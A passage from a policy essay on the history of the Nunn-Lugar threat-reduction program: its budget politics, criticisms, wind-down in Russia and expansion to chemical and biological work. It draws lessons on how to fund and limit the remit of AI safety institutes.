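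Supporters replied that Russia received equipment and services, not cash. This answers a worry about theft but not Solomon's argument. If Russia had planned to spend $10 million scrapping a submarine and the United States paid instead, Russia could spend that money elsewhere.

A better reply was that Russia would not have paid. If so, American help freed no Russian money, and without that help Russia would have modernized its forces anyway and left the old weapons where they were. But an arms control treaty already required Russia to eliminate many of its missiles, and the Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably afford to comply. Solomon's objection therefore has some force for those missiles, but much less for the safe transport of warheads out of Ukraine or for guarding nuclear material that Russia had neglected.

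Some spending was wasteful. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, but the plant stood idle because Russia used the fuel to launch spacecraft.

### Why the program kept its money

Having sponsors from both parties helped Nunn-Lugar more than it helped the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, whose Republican sponsor soon left the Senate. Nunn retired in January 1997, but Lugar remained in the Senate as a member of the majority party, and Domenici had joined him as a sponsor. They could defend a specific sum in negotiations each year. For fiscal 1998, the House voted to cut the Pentagon's program to $284.7 million, but the Senate approved the full request of $382.2 million, and the Senate's figure prevailed.

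Keeping the money in the defense budget helped in two ways. Lawmakers could judge the program as a way to reduce a military threat rather than as foreign aid, which the House had long been suspicious of. The sum the Senate approved in 1991 was also only about one-sixth of 1 percent of that year's defense budget, whereas the foreign aid budget, which Dole had wanted to use for any humanitarian aid, was only $15 billion.

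The arrangement also influenced what the program did. Some analysts thought the program focused on destroying missiles because the Pentagon preferred that work, while bomb material in poorly guarded buildings got too little attention. Russian officials were also reluctant to let Americans into those buildings. Congress gave the Energy Department $57 million of the $94 million it added for fiscal 1997. An AI testing program inside a defense agency might similarly drift toward military uses of AI even if its budget were secure, a risk to weigh against the appeal of the security label that Britain's AISI adopted.

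Destroyed missiles, like cataloged asteroids, were easy to count, and later supporters could use the totals to defend the program. But these results can't explain how the program survived its first three years, when it had few to show and some members of Congress suspected that it was spending its money on flights and hotels. It needed sponsors to protect it until the results arrived.

### After Russia

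Most of the Russian work ended because Russia no longer wanted it, which no change in how Washington labeled or budgeted the program could have prevented. The agreement that gave American contractors legal protection expired on June 17, 2013. By then, Russia could afford to do much of the work itself and didn't want Americans at its sensitive military sites. Lugar later told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the act's span had "really run out" about then. The two countries kept a narrower agreement on nuclear materials, but late in 2014, after its attack on Ukraine, Russia also refused further help with securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

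The program had already begun working outside the former Soviet Union. In 2002, Lugar proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of the program's money there. The House blocked this, then accepted it a year later for short-term projects only. The Bush administration first used this authority in 2004, to help Albania destroy chemical weapons. Congress later dropped the short-term restriction, and the program went on to help destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

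The largest shift in spending was toward biology. The Pentagon first used this money to dismantle the Soviet biological weapons complex, but later spent much of it on making foreign laboratories safer and on systems for detecting disease outbreaks, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Biological work made up nearly 60 percent of the program's 2016 budget request, or roughly $210 million.

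This is dilution if the program's original purpose was only to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, but the 1991 act also covered chemical and "other weapons", and Nunn had warned about biological ones at the time. There is also little sign that the new work took money from the old. In 2005, while the program was expanding abroad, the American and Russian presidents agreed to speed up work on securing nuclear warheads, and that work received extra money. When the Russian projects ended, the Pentagon's budget for the program fell by more than a third in one year, so officials did not just keep the money and find new uses for it.

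The expansion therefore looks more like sensible adaptation than drift, at least for the chemical weapons in Albania and Syria. The disease work is less clear. A laboratory that can identify anthrax is useful against terrorists, but it will mostly be used to test for ordinary infections, and a health agency could reasonably pay for it.

The House's 2003 restriction could be useful to other programs. Congress capped spending on the new purpose, foreign projects, at $50 million out of $450.8 million, rather than reserving money for the original one. An AI safety institute that took on fraud or product standards could accept a similar cap on that work. The cap would be easy to audit and would not require anyone to define "safety".
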